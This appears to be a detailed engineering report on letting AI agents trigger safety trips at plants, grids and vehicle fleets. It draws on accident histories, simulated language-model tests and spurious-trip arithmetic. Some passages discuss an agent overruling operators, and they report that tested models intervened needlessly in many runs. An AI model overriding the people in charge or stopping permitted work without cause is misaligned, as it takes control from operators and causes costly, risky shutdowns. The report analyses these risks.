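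Stopping the feed and the furnace at 11:50, when the tower was less than 60% full, would almost certainly have prevented the overflow. But an agent that is only allowed to trigger trips can use only those that engineers have built, and the tower had none for a high level. The furnace had a low-flow trip. Triggering that alone would have removed the heat that later expanded the liquid, but cold feed would still have filled the tower by about 14:00 unless somebody closed the inlet. The refinery's supervisors had also started the unit with a level transmitter they knew to be faulty, and one supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the alarms, so they might have switched off an AI agent too.

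### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Later that year, on 11 December, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot north of London. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. The tank had both a gauge with three alarms and an independent switch that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major accident hazards.

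At 03:05 the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels. The switch did not work because the contractors had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. Petrol had begun to overflow by 05:37 and exploded soon after 06:00.

The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). By 03:20, another 140 cubic metres should have raised the level, but the gauge showed no change. This was suspicious but not conclusive, because the depot's staff had no data on the flow in that pipeline and a tank could supply road tankers while it was filling. However, the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Staff had often failed to log this, so an agent would have had to find the earlier flat lines in the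 gauge's history. If it had, it could have called for a trip more than two hours before the overflow.

The trip would probably have worked, because the known fault was in the switch, and an agent connected to the same shutdown circuit could have closed the pipeline valves without that switch. That connection would have mattered a great deal, because the emergency stop button on the supervisors' screen had never been connected to anything.

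Buncefield therefore supports trip-only permission better than Texas City does, but much simpler measures could also have prevented it, such as the padlock or proper use of the gauge software. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the software could compare a tank's intended movement with its actual one and raise an alarm if they differed. Nobody appears to have set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

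### Three Mile Island: protection that people turned down

At about 04:00 on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

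The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, and concluded that the system was too full. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one off and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. In fact, steam bubbles were soon forming around the reactor core and pushing water into the pressuriser.

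The Commission considered falling pressure at a constant temperature a clear sign of a leak, and this sign was present within five minutes. At 04:11 an alarm signaled water in the bottom of the containment building, and at 04:15 a safety disc burst on the tank collecting the escaping water. An agent that could interpret these signs together would have known there was a leak by 04:20 at the latest. The top of the core was above water by 06:15, if not earlier.

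A trip-only agent could have done nothing useful with this knowledge, because the reactor had already tripped. If the company had also let the agent start the emergency pumps, operators who believed the pumps were causing harm would have turned them down again. To prevent that, the agent would have needed permission to overrule people, which would be dangerous whenever they were right.

Advice had a better chance of stopping the leak. At about 06:00, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked by telephone whether the operators had closed a backup valve behind the leaking one. Someone closed it at 06:22, which stopped the leak, but the Commission could not establish that the question had prompted this.

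### What an agent would add to a fixed check

At Texas City, a few lines of conventional code comparing the inflow, the outflow and the level would have given the same warning as an AI agent. Such code is easier to test, and engineers could connect it to a trip. At Buncefield, the code would also have needed flow data from the pipeline's operator.

Defenders of AI can reply that somebody has to think of a check before writing it. Sudarshan and Seider note in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* that hazard studies had not identified the root cause of the Texas City explosion. An agent that understood the process might apply the same reasoning to every tank and tower on a site, including those whose dangers nobody had listed. Experiments are needed to find out whether current AI can do this.

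### Tests of language models on simulated plants

Many of these experiments use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used since 1993 as a standard test for control methods. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) placed a language model above the plant's ordinary control loops. The model could change the loops' targets within limits, switch on prepared protective controls or order a shutdown.

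With the control loops alone, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet 5 in charge and set to reason at length, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39. The model identified the right cause at least once in each of the 15 runs where the plant would otherwise have tripped. In one of them, an alarm activated the model after 2.9 hours, about three hours before the trip would have happened.

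A table of fixed rules kept the plant within limits as often as the model did, so the model was no better at preventing a trip. The model was better at identifying the cause of the danger, which the rules did in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs.

The model also relied on conventional software. Before each call, that software calculated trends, the time left before each limit and whether the material flows balanced. The last of these calculations was missing at Texas City. In one scenario, the software did not report how far the product was from its commanded grade, and the model took no action in any of three runs. When Alhazmi added that figure, the model corrected the grade every time. An agent like this may overlook a problem if the engineers leave out the quantity that reveals it.

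The agent's schedule would have been a weakness at Buncefield. The software ran the model when a new alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours. Since the stuck gauge set off no alarm, the agent might not have checked Tank 912 until about 05:05, half an hour before the overflow. More frequent checks would be affordable, because the model cost only $2.32 per 48-hour run.

Other results are less favourable. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven language models data from 150 Tennessee Eastman runs and asked them to choose among six possible conditions. They were right 64.67% of the time on their own. When Kim also gave them the answer of a specialist program, they improved to 77.43%, but the specialist alone scored 83.33%. The models often rejected its correct answers. When a model's own first answer was wrong and the specialist's was right, the model failed to switch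 in 140 of 295 cases. (Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, so a better program may exist.)

In at least 92.76% of the cases, either the model or the specialist had the right answer. Designers of a trip input could use this by letting either one trigger a trip, so the model wouldn't have to choose between their answers. The plant would then get false alarms from both.

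Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested agents on another simulated plant, with a reactor, a distillation column and 11 independent safety functions. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With agents built on three small language models and a separate check on each proposed action, between 5 and 8 did. A fourth, smaller model did worse when another language model checked its actions (15 stops) than without that check (13), but fixed rules for rejecting unsuitable actions cut its total to 7.

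These numbers measure how well agents avoid shutdowns, whereas a trip-only agent has to recognise when one is necessary. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) likewise want agents to bring a plant to a safe operating mode without a trip. Alhazmi counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, and none of the models ordered one. The models also intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no intervention, which matters for the cost of needless stops.

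The most relevant part of *OperAItor* may be the four scenarios in which the column's condenser loses cooling. In these, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action the agent could take to keep the plant running. Researchers could test trip-only permission by disabling the safety function in such a scenario and recording whether the agent calls for a shutdown in time.

### How closely simulated faults resemble real ones

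Nobody knows exactly how well these results would carry over to a real plant. Alhazmi notes that no published study has measured the gap between simulation and reality when language models do this kind of control.

At Texas City, the level transmitter, an alarm switch and a flow reading were all wrong at once, and the glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read. Alhazmi's scenarios contained no sensor faults, and the simulated trips responded to the true state of the plant, so a false reading could not prevent a trip. *OperAItor* can simulate a biased pressure sensor and several faults together, which is closer to a real accident. But in one of its set-ups, the agent could test its actions on an exact copy of the simulated plant, which would not be possible with a real plant.

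Simulations also tend to begin with a plant running normally, but CSB cites 15 years of company data showing that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. Operators departed from the written procedure in most of the Texas City start-ups, so even an accurate simulation of that procedure would have misrepresented what they did.

Real failures are too rare to supply the missing data. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) describes failure-detection rules for an ethylene oxidation plant that were derived from simulations. The researchers planned to add real failures when data became available. They also proposed using several agents and trusting a warning more when more of them agreed. But if all the agents had learned from the same simulator, they could all make the same mistake.

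### How many demands it takes to prove detection

Suppose a company claims that its agent catches at least 90% of demands. If the true share were only 90%, the chance of catching *n* independent demands in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 demands and 4.7% for 29. The company therefore needs 29 successes in a row to support its claim with 95% confidence. If the agent misses one, the company needs 46 demands in total.

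| Share the agent must catch | Demands without a miss | Time needed on the vessel, at one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 50 years |
| At least 90% | 29 | 290 years |
| At least 99% | 299 | 2,990 years |

The earlier estimate of the agent's benefit assumed that it would notice only half of the dangerous pressure rises that a failed transmitter misses. Five successes would be enough to show this, but all five would have to occur while the SIS transmitter was broken. With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044 for the transmitter, a dangerous pressure rise coincides with a broken transmitter about once in 2,300 years, so five would take more than 11,000 years. Catching pressure rises while the transmitter works is weaker evidence, because the agent may be reading the same high pressure as the SIS.

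A company could pool results from many plants. Three hundred similar vessels would produce about 30 demands a year. The vessels would need similar sensors, contents and maintenance as well as similar designs, or success on one would be poor evidence of success on another.

The same arithmetic applies to simulations. In Alhazmi's simulations, the model correctly diagnosed all 15 dangerous runs, but these were five scenarios, each repeated three times with different measurement noise. Counted as five independent tests, they show with 95% confidence that the model finds the cause at least 55% of the time for dangers like those five. If all 15 runs had been independent, that figure would be 82%.

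### Replays and generated accidents

Replaying recorded incidents is one way to test an agent without waiting for new ones. It suits a trip-only agent better than one that operates the plant. A trip-only agent doesn't affect the process until it calls for a trip, so the recorded readings up to that point are exactly the ones it would have received. An agent that moved valves would have changed the readings from its first action.

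Famous accidents make poor tests for language models because their training data probably included the investigation reports. A model that recognises the Texas City tower can recall the outcome instead of detecting the danger from the instrument readings. Testers can rename the instruments and change the numbers, or use incidents that companies have never published. They also need recordings of uneventful start-ups, since an agent that trips every start-up would catch the fatal one even if it couldn't tell dangerous start-ups from safe ones.

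Engineers can make a harder test by altering the recording of an ordinary demand. For example, they could take a recording in which the vessel's pressure rose to 50 bar and the SIS acted correctly, then replace the SIS transmitter's signal with a frozen reading of 39 bar. If the agent still called for a trip, it must have used other evidence, such as the flows or the temperature. The test would be fair only if the engineers also altered every other reading that the fault would have affected.

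Where there are no recordings, simulation can produce rare accidents efficiently. Sudarshan and Seider use forward-flux sampling, a technique from molecular physics. They add random disturbances to a simulated reactor and save its state whenever it crosses the first of several thresholds between normal operation and danger. They then start many new runs from each saved state and keep those that reach the next threshold.

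If a run must pass four thresholds to end in an accident, and one in ten of the runs that reach each threshold passes it, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000. Simulating complete runs would take about 10,000 attempts to produce one accident. Simulating each stage separately, with 100 runs per stage, would produce about ten accidents from 400 runs.

The method also gives each saved state a probability of ending in an accident. Sudarshan and Seider trained several kinds of model to predict this probability from readings such as temperature and concentration. Such predictions could help supply the chance of harm that the consequence test requires. They worked with two simulated reactors, one of which makes polystyrene. Their method can find unexpected routes to an accident, but only those that the simulation allows. For example, a simulation of Tank 912 that contained only liquid, pumps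 and valves would not have produced a route involving a missing padlock.

A company can combine recordings and simulations with shadow running, in which it records the agent's trip decisions without carrying them out. *Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the agent with deliberate faults, then shadow running, then letting it give advice, and finally allowing it controlled action. Because demands are rare, a company would learn faster from the faults that precede them. Tank 912's gauge stuck 14 times in about 100 days. At that rate, 29 cases would take about seven months, and an agent that noticed them all would have shown that it catches at least 90% of stuck gauges on that tank. The company would still have to test separately whether the agent can recognise a blocked outlet or a corroded wall.

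## Whether stopping is the safe direction

An AI agent can correctly recognise a danger and still do harm if the shutdown it triggers makes the situation worse. Closing the gas vessel's inlet rarely does, because the vessel can stay closed for days. Stopping is riskier for aircraft, reactors that need cooling and power stations that supply a city, where protective actions have sometimes injured people or spread a failure.

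### Safe states in different industries

Oil and gas plants usually shut down in an emergency because their hazards can escalate quickly. Lundteigen gives typical safe states for several other systems, which fall into four groups.

| Safe state | Examples | What could happen if everything stopped at once |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Offshore platform, gas vessel | Lost production and a restart |
| Finish a step, then stop | Chemical reactor during some reactions | Runaway reaction |
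| Stop, but keep a service running | Nuclear reactor, which still needs cooling water | Overheated fuel |
| Carry on, perhaps at reduced power | Aircraft flying to the nearest airport, ship sailing to the nearest port | Loss of control |

Tripping a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6 or 7% of full power. The reactor at Three Mile Island tripped within seconds, but its core later overheated because it lacked cooling water. An agent at such a plant could safely be allowed to trip the reactor, but not to stop the cooling pumps.

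Some protective actions start something instead of stopping it, such as inflating a car's airbag. Lundteigen uses this example to show that moving to a safe state can itself be dangerous, because an airbag that inflates during ordinary driving can make the driver lose control. If no state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises engineers to choose the one that is safe in the most critical operating mode, although moving to that state may then do harm in the other modes.

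### Aircraft that pitched down on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The Airbus A330's flight computers use these units to find the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the computers lower the nose. Two minutes after the false readings began, they lowered it although the aircraft was flying normally. The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

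The aircraft had enough redundant units for voting, and the ATSB found that the other two were working correctly. When one reading differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They accepted another false spike if it arrived just as that period ended. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, far more than any test programme could fly. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

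The reliability figures that process plants use would not have revealed this flaw either. A protective function can have a very low probability of failure on demand (PFD) and still act when it shouldn't. A needless action mostly costs money in the case of the vessel, but for an aircraft, engineers have to treat it as a dangerous failure and set a separate limit for it.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a protective function called MCAS acted repeatedly on false data. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose if the angle of attack became too large. It used only one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS kept lowering it until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. False data also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines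 flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the angle rises too far.

Like a trip-only agent, MCAS could take only one protective action. That restriction did not make it safe, because the aircraft had to keep flying and the pilots had only minutes to work out what was moving the tail. By contrast, an operator who suspects that an agent has closed the vessel's inlet by mistake can take an hour to check before resetting it. When a mistaken action can kill within minutes, people need an immediate override, which a latched trip does not give them.

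### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

A car is easier to stop than an aircraft, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Developers of driverless taxis therefore often program them to pull over after a collision.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Occupy SF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*, and she suffered critical injuries. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after such a collision.

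Waymo's driverless taxis caused trouble by staying where they were during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation had cut the power to nearly a third of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo programs its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a taxi sometimes waits for a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

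Suppose, for example, that 800 cars each send one request every ten hours, and a worker takes two minutes to answer it. The company then receives 80 requests an hour, and three workers can answer 90. If a power cut leads every car to send a request every half hour, the company receives up to 1,600 an hour, but the three workers can still answer only 90. Most of the cars are soon stopped and waiting, even though each one is following a sensible rule.

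*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these, which leaves up to 64 in which somebody had to retrieve it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

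None of this proves that any particular car should have kept going. A car that crossed a dark junction without confirmation might have hit somebody, and nobody knows how many crashes the stops prevented. SFMTA concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

The harm came mainly from how many cars stopped and where. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a company might have to move particular cars first. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He also warned that thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake.

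Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Human confirmation had been a precaution, but at this scale it had become a source of danger. Outsiders can't easily judge whether more staff would have solved the problem, because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators it has per car, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Flooding can also cause such jams. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

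A fault inside the fleet can have the same effect. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops and that some passengers were stranded on an expressway. Police knew of no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped taxis.

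### How disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal

A power station that disconnects itself from the grid protects its own equipment but disturbs the rest of the grid. On 28 April 2025, a series of such disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal, cutting power to more than 50 million people.

The failure involved reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing, so the voltage rose. The power lines also carried less current and therefore absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further. The higher voltage then tripped more plants.

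Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence, following the final report of the European expert panel that investigated.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
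| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection disconnects the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the grid collapses |

As the plants disconnected, the grid's frequency fell. Automatic equipment responded by cutting off customers (load shedding), which is normally the right response to a shortage of generation. But the customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, so cutting it off raised the voltage again. Bialek adds that the blackout would have happened even without the load shedding.

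Many of the plants should not have tripped. Bialek notes that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the permitted maximum of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, after all the losses in the table. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that many protection settings broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass. The experts could not establish why most of the plants in the 12:33:17 group tripped. The grid was also short of equipment to lower the voltage quickly, so the trips alone do not explain the collapse.

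### A relay that worked as designed

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is a clearer case of correct protective actions spreading a failure. Relays on a transmission line use its voltage and current to calculate the apparent impedance, Z = V / I. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a relay disconnects the line if Z falls far enough. A backup setting, called zone 3, detects short circuits well beyond the end of the line in case other relays fail.

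A heavily overloaded line can produce the same measurements as a distant short circuit. If the voltage falls to 85% of normal and the current rises to 2.5 times normal, Z (voltage divided by current) falls to 0.85 / 2.5, or 34% of its usual value.

At 16:05:57 on August 14, 2003, a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line in Ohio. The line had no fault, but it was overloaded because other lines had already failed. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, concluded that "the relay operated as it was designed to do." The power shifted to other lines, which then overloaded and disconnected too. About seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

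Protecting one part of the grid sometimes endangered another. In western New York, load shedding and a split in the grid left more generation than the remaining customers needed. The frequency rose to 63.4 hertz, well above the normal 60, and five nuclear units tripped. A tripped nuclear unit needs power from the grid or its own backup generators to keep cooling its fuel.

Other trips limited the damage. The failure stopped spreading once enough lines had tripped to separate the northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation and shed load quickly. In 2025, disconnecting the lines to France similarly protected the rest of Europe.

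An AI agent with trip-only permission could not have prevented the Sammis-Star trip, because it can trigger trips but can't block them. It might have helped by shedding load. The task force's modelling suggests that automatically disconnecting some customers in northeast Ohio as the voltage fell, at or before 16:09:06, might have removed the overloads that spread the failure.

The investigators also considered whether a region could have protected itself by disconnecting from its neighbours before the power surge arrived. They advised against this because disconnecting could have caused swings as damaging as the surge, and because they found no event or symptom that could have triggered it in time. An agent would therefore have needed to know which disconnection would help, and that depended on conditions across a grid covering several states and a Canadian province.

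### Starting again after a stop

Most trips are followed by a restart, which is also risky. The Texas City accident happened during a start-up. If the tenfold start-up risk in the company's data applies per hour, a one-day start-up carries as much risk as ten days of normal running. A needless trip that leads to such a start-up would add about nine days' worth of normal running risk, minus the risk the plant avoids while it is shut down.

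A plant that trips more often will therefore have a larger share of its incidents during start-ups. That share would be about 5% with two one-day start-ups a year and about 37% with 20.

One reason for the extra risk is that start-ups often require bypassing protective trips. A trip that stops a furnace when the flow is too low would also prevent anyone from starting it, since the flow begins at zero. Operators also do more by hand, following steps they may perform only once or twice a year. Shutting down has its own dangers, because pipes and joints contract as they cool and may begin to leak. An emergency trip can also leave material halfway through the process.

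The tenfold figure is only a rough guide to how much risk an agent's trips would add. It comes from one company and does not separate restarts after a trip from restarts after long maintenance, when workers have opened and reassembled the equipment. A plant that has been down for two hours after a trip may be much easier to restart than the Texas City tower was after a month.

Power grids are also difficult to restart. Power Magazine lists six areas of Spain where attempts to restart from local power plants failed, so operators had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. In New England in 2003, much of the customer load reconnected automatically soon after the region separated from the failing grid. The voltage dropped again, and operators had to disconnect about 500 MW by hand to prevent a collapse. This supports reserving restarts for people, as trip-only permission does.

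New York City's 1977 blackout is evidence against a complete ban on automatic restarts. Lightning disconnected two transmission lines, and one reconnected itself in about two seconds. The other stayed disconnected, so the city lost its last connection to the northwest. A fault caused by lightning usually disappears at once, and waiting for a person to reconnect the line can do more harm than trying to reconnect it automatically.

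### Features that make a stop dangerous

One sign that stopping may be unsafe is that other people or equipment depend on whatever stops. In San Francisco, ambulances and buses needed the lanes where the taxis had stopped. Spain's grid depended on its solar plants to hold down the voltage as well as to supply electricity, so a planner who counted only the lost megawatts would have missed the loss of voltage control. For the vessel, a company would have to ask what uses the gas downstream and where the incoming gas goes when the inlet closes.

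A stop may also leave stored energy in place. Closing the vessel's inlet keeps more gas from entering, but the gas already inside stays at 43 bar. If a fire is heating the steel, the pressure will keep rising. A hot reactor or a half-finished chemical batch is even more dangerous, because it keeps producing heat after the trip.

Whether a moving vehicle can stop safely depends on when and where it stops. The Cruise taxi would have done less harm by staying still, but a taxi that stays still on an expressway may cause a collision. An aircraft cannot stop safely until it lands. In these cases an agent needs a prepared manoeuvre, and somebody has to decide in advance when that manoeuvre would be wrong.

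Stops that are harmless one at a time can also be dangerous together. Suppose a pipeline delivers 1,000 units of gas an hour to ten identical vessels, each of which normally takes 100 and can take at most 140. If two vessels close, the other eight receive 125 each and can continue. If three close, the remaining seven receive about 143 each, which is over their limit, and their safety functions may shut them all down.

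Suppose also that an agent on each vessel needlessly closes it for one day a year. If the ten agents make mistakes independently, three or more vessels will be closed on the same day about once in 1,100 years. But if all ten run the same model, one faulty software update could close every vessel at once. The company could prevent this by letting the agents close no more than two vessels at a time without an operator's approval. The limit would apply only to the agents, so each vessel's own 50-bar trip would still work.

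### Finding the dangers in advance

Defenders of trip-only permission can answer that engineers already look for these features. A team that knows its process can list what depends on each unit, where energy remains after a trip and which units might stop together. It can then let the agent trigger only the trips that pass this review. On the vessel, the agent might be allowed to close the inlet but not to cut power to the whole site. At a nuclear plant, it could call only for a trip that leaves the cooling pumps running.

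Past accidents give this reply some support, because several of the dangers were already known. A 1965 blackout began when a backup relay disconnected one of five lines from a power plant in Ontario, and the other four tripped within 2.5 seconds. The staff had not known at what load the relay would act. Power Magazine reports that the root causes of the Iberian blackout closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in southeast Europe. San Francisco has spent years planning for earthquakes. These failures could have been easier to prevent if the people responsible had acted on what others already knew.

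Qantas 72 is harder to explain in this way, because the flaw appeared only when false spikes arrived at a particular interval. Grids and vehicle fleets are also difficult, because the effect of a stop depends on what many other units do at the same moment. Bialek warns that engineers understand individual inverters, the devices that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, but do not yet understand well how thousands of them behave together. An analysis can also go out of date. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they worked during smaller power cuts.

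A plant-by-plant review is therefore most convincing for equipment like the vessel, where a stop affects few other units and the layout changes slowly. For larger systems, a company would also have to rehearse many simultaneous stops. SFMTA wants regulators to require this of robotaxi companies, through joint exercises with the city and emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

The Iberian investigators recommended an easier precaution, examining every unexpected generator trip during normal operation and correcting faulty settings before they contribute to a blackout. A company could do the same with its agent's trips. If closing one vessel raised the pressure in its neighbours more than the engineers had predicted, the company would withdraw the agent's permission for that trip until the engineers found out why.

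## How often an AI agent would stop a plant needlessly, and at what cost

An AI agent that can trip a plant by itself will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. Even where stopping is safe, as with the gas vessel, each of these spurious trips has a cost. IEC 61511 requires companies to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function, so a company that adds an agent has to decide how many spurious trips a year it will accept. Ye notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020) that safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they are preoccupied with the probability of failure on demand. The standard also gives no formulas for the spurious trip rate.

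### Three costs of a needless trip

The most visible cost of a needless shutdown is lost production. Restarting the plant is also risky, as the Texas City accident illustrates. Ye points out that people have to investigate the trip and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand add in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that stopping and starting stresses the equipment.

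Third, needless trips reduce operators' trust. Operators who have seen a function trip for no reason several times may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, and it then can't trip when it's needed.

### Tripping alone or by agreement

A transmitter that gives a false high reading λ times a year causes λ spurious trips a year if it can trip the vessel alone. Ye derives the rates for other voting arrangements from λ, the average time D it takes to repair a failed channel, and the share β of failures that affect every channel at once.

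The table assumes that each transmitter gives a false reading once every ten years, that a repair takes a day and that β is 10%. The last column uses the figures given earlier for the vessel: one hidden dangerous fault per million hours and one test a year.

| Voting | Spurious trips a year | One spurious trip every | PFD of the transmitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ | 10 years | 0.0044 |
| 1oo2 | 2λ | 5 years | 0.0005 |
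| 2oo2 | 2(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ | 100 years | 0.0088 |
| 2oo3 | 6(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ | 99 years | 0.0005 |

Requiring two transmitters to agree before a trip (2oo2) makes spurious trips ten times rarer than with one transmitter, but it doubles the chance of failing to trip when a shutdown is needed. Adding a third transmitter and requiring any two to agree (2oo3) avoids most of this trade-off. In both arrangements, nearly all the remaining spurious trips come from faults that affect more than one transmitter at once (the βλ term), because two transmitters rarely give independent false readings on the same day.

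An agent with trip-only permission acts as the second channel in a one-out-of-two vote, where either channel can trip the plant. When the channels have different false-trip rates, Ye's formula becomes λ₁ + λ₂, so the agent adds its full false-trip rate to the plant's existing rate. If the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips needlessly once in ten years and the agent does so once a month, the total is 12.1 false trips a year.

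Requiring the agent and the SIS to agree would nearly eliminate these trips. If each false signal lasted a day and the two had no common causes, they would coincide about once in 150 years. But both would then have to respond to a real demand. If the SIS responds to 99% of demands (a PFD of 0.01) and the agent catches 90%, the chance of a miss would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11%, compared with 1% for the SIS alone.

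A better arrangement leaves the SIS free to trip alone and requires agreement only for the agent's calls:

valve closes = SIS trips OR (agent calls for a trip AND a second check agrees)

The second check could simply compare the flows in and out. If it confirmed one in 20 of the agent's false trips, they would fall from 12 a year to 0.6. If the agent and the check each independently detected 90% of real dangers, both would detect 81%.

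Most of an agent's false trips would probably come from false demands, which Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish from internal failures. In a false demand, working equipment responds to something harmless, as when a flame detector reacts to reflected sunlight or a welder's torch. Engineers can often predict how frequently a transmitter will fail, but they can't predict the number of false demands from data on hardware failures.

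### A break-even rate for one plant

The acceptable number of false trips depends on what the agent prevents. The figures below are illustrative and describe a plant larger than the vessel.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Real demands | 0.1 a year |
| PFD of the existing protection | 0.01 |
| Share of the missed demands that the agent catches | 90% |
| Cost of an accident | $500 million |
| Cost of a trip, in lost production and work | $1 million |
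| Chance of the same accident at each restart | 1 in 10,000 |

Without the agent, the plant has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year. The agent prevents 90% of them, or 0.0009 a year, which is worth $450,000. Each false trip costs $1 million plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 million, or $1.05 million altogether. The agent therefore pays for itself as long as it causes fewer than

450,000 / 1,050,000 ≈ 0.43 false trips a year,

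or about one every 28 months.

Safety alone sets a second limit of nine false trips a year. Each trip requires a restart, and nine restarts cause 9 / 10,000 = 0.0009 accidents a year, as many as the agent prevents. Above that rate, the agent makes the plant more dangerous, whatever downtime costs.

Between the two limits, the agent makes the plant safer but costs more than it saves. At three false trips a year, it would prevent 0.0006 accidents a year after allowing for the restarts, and cost $3 million a year in downtime. That is $5 billion for each accident avoided, ten times the assumed cost of an accident.

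Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Pays for itself below (false trips a year) | Adds accidents above (false trips a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 9 |
| Existing PFD is 0.1 | 4.3 | 90 |
| Existing PFD is 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.9 |
| Agent catches 45% of missed demands | 0.21 | 4.5 |
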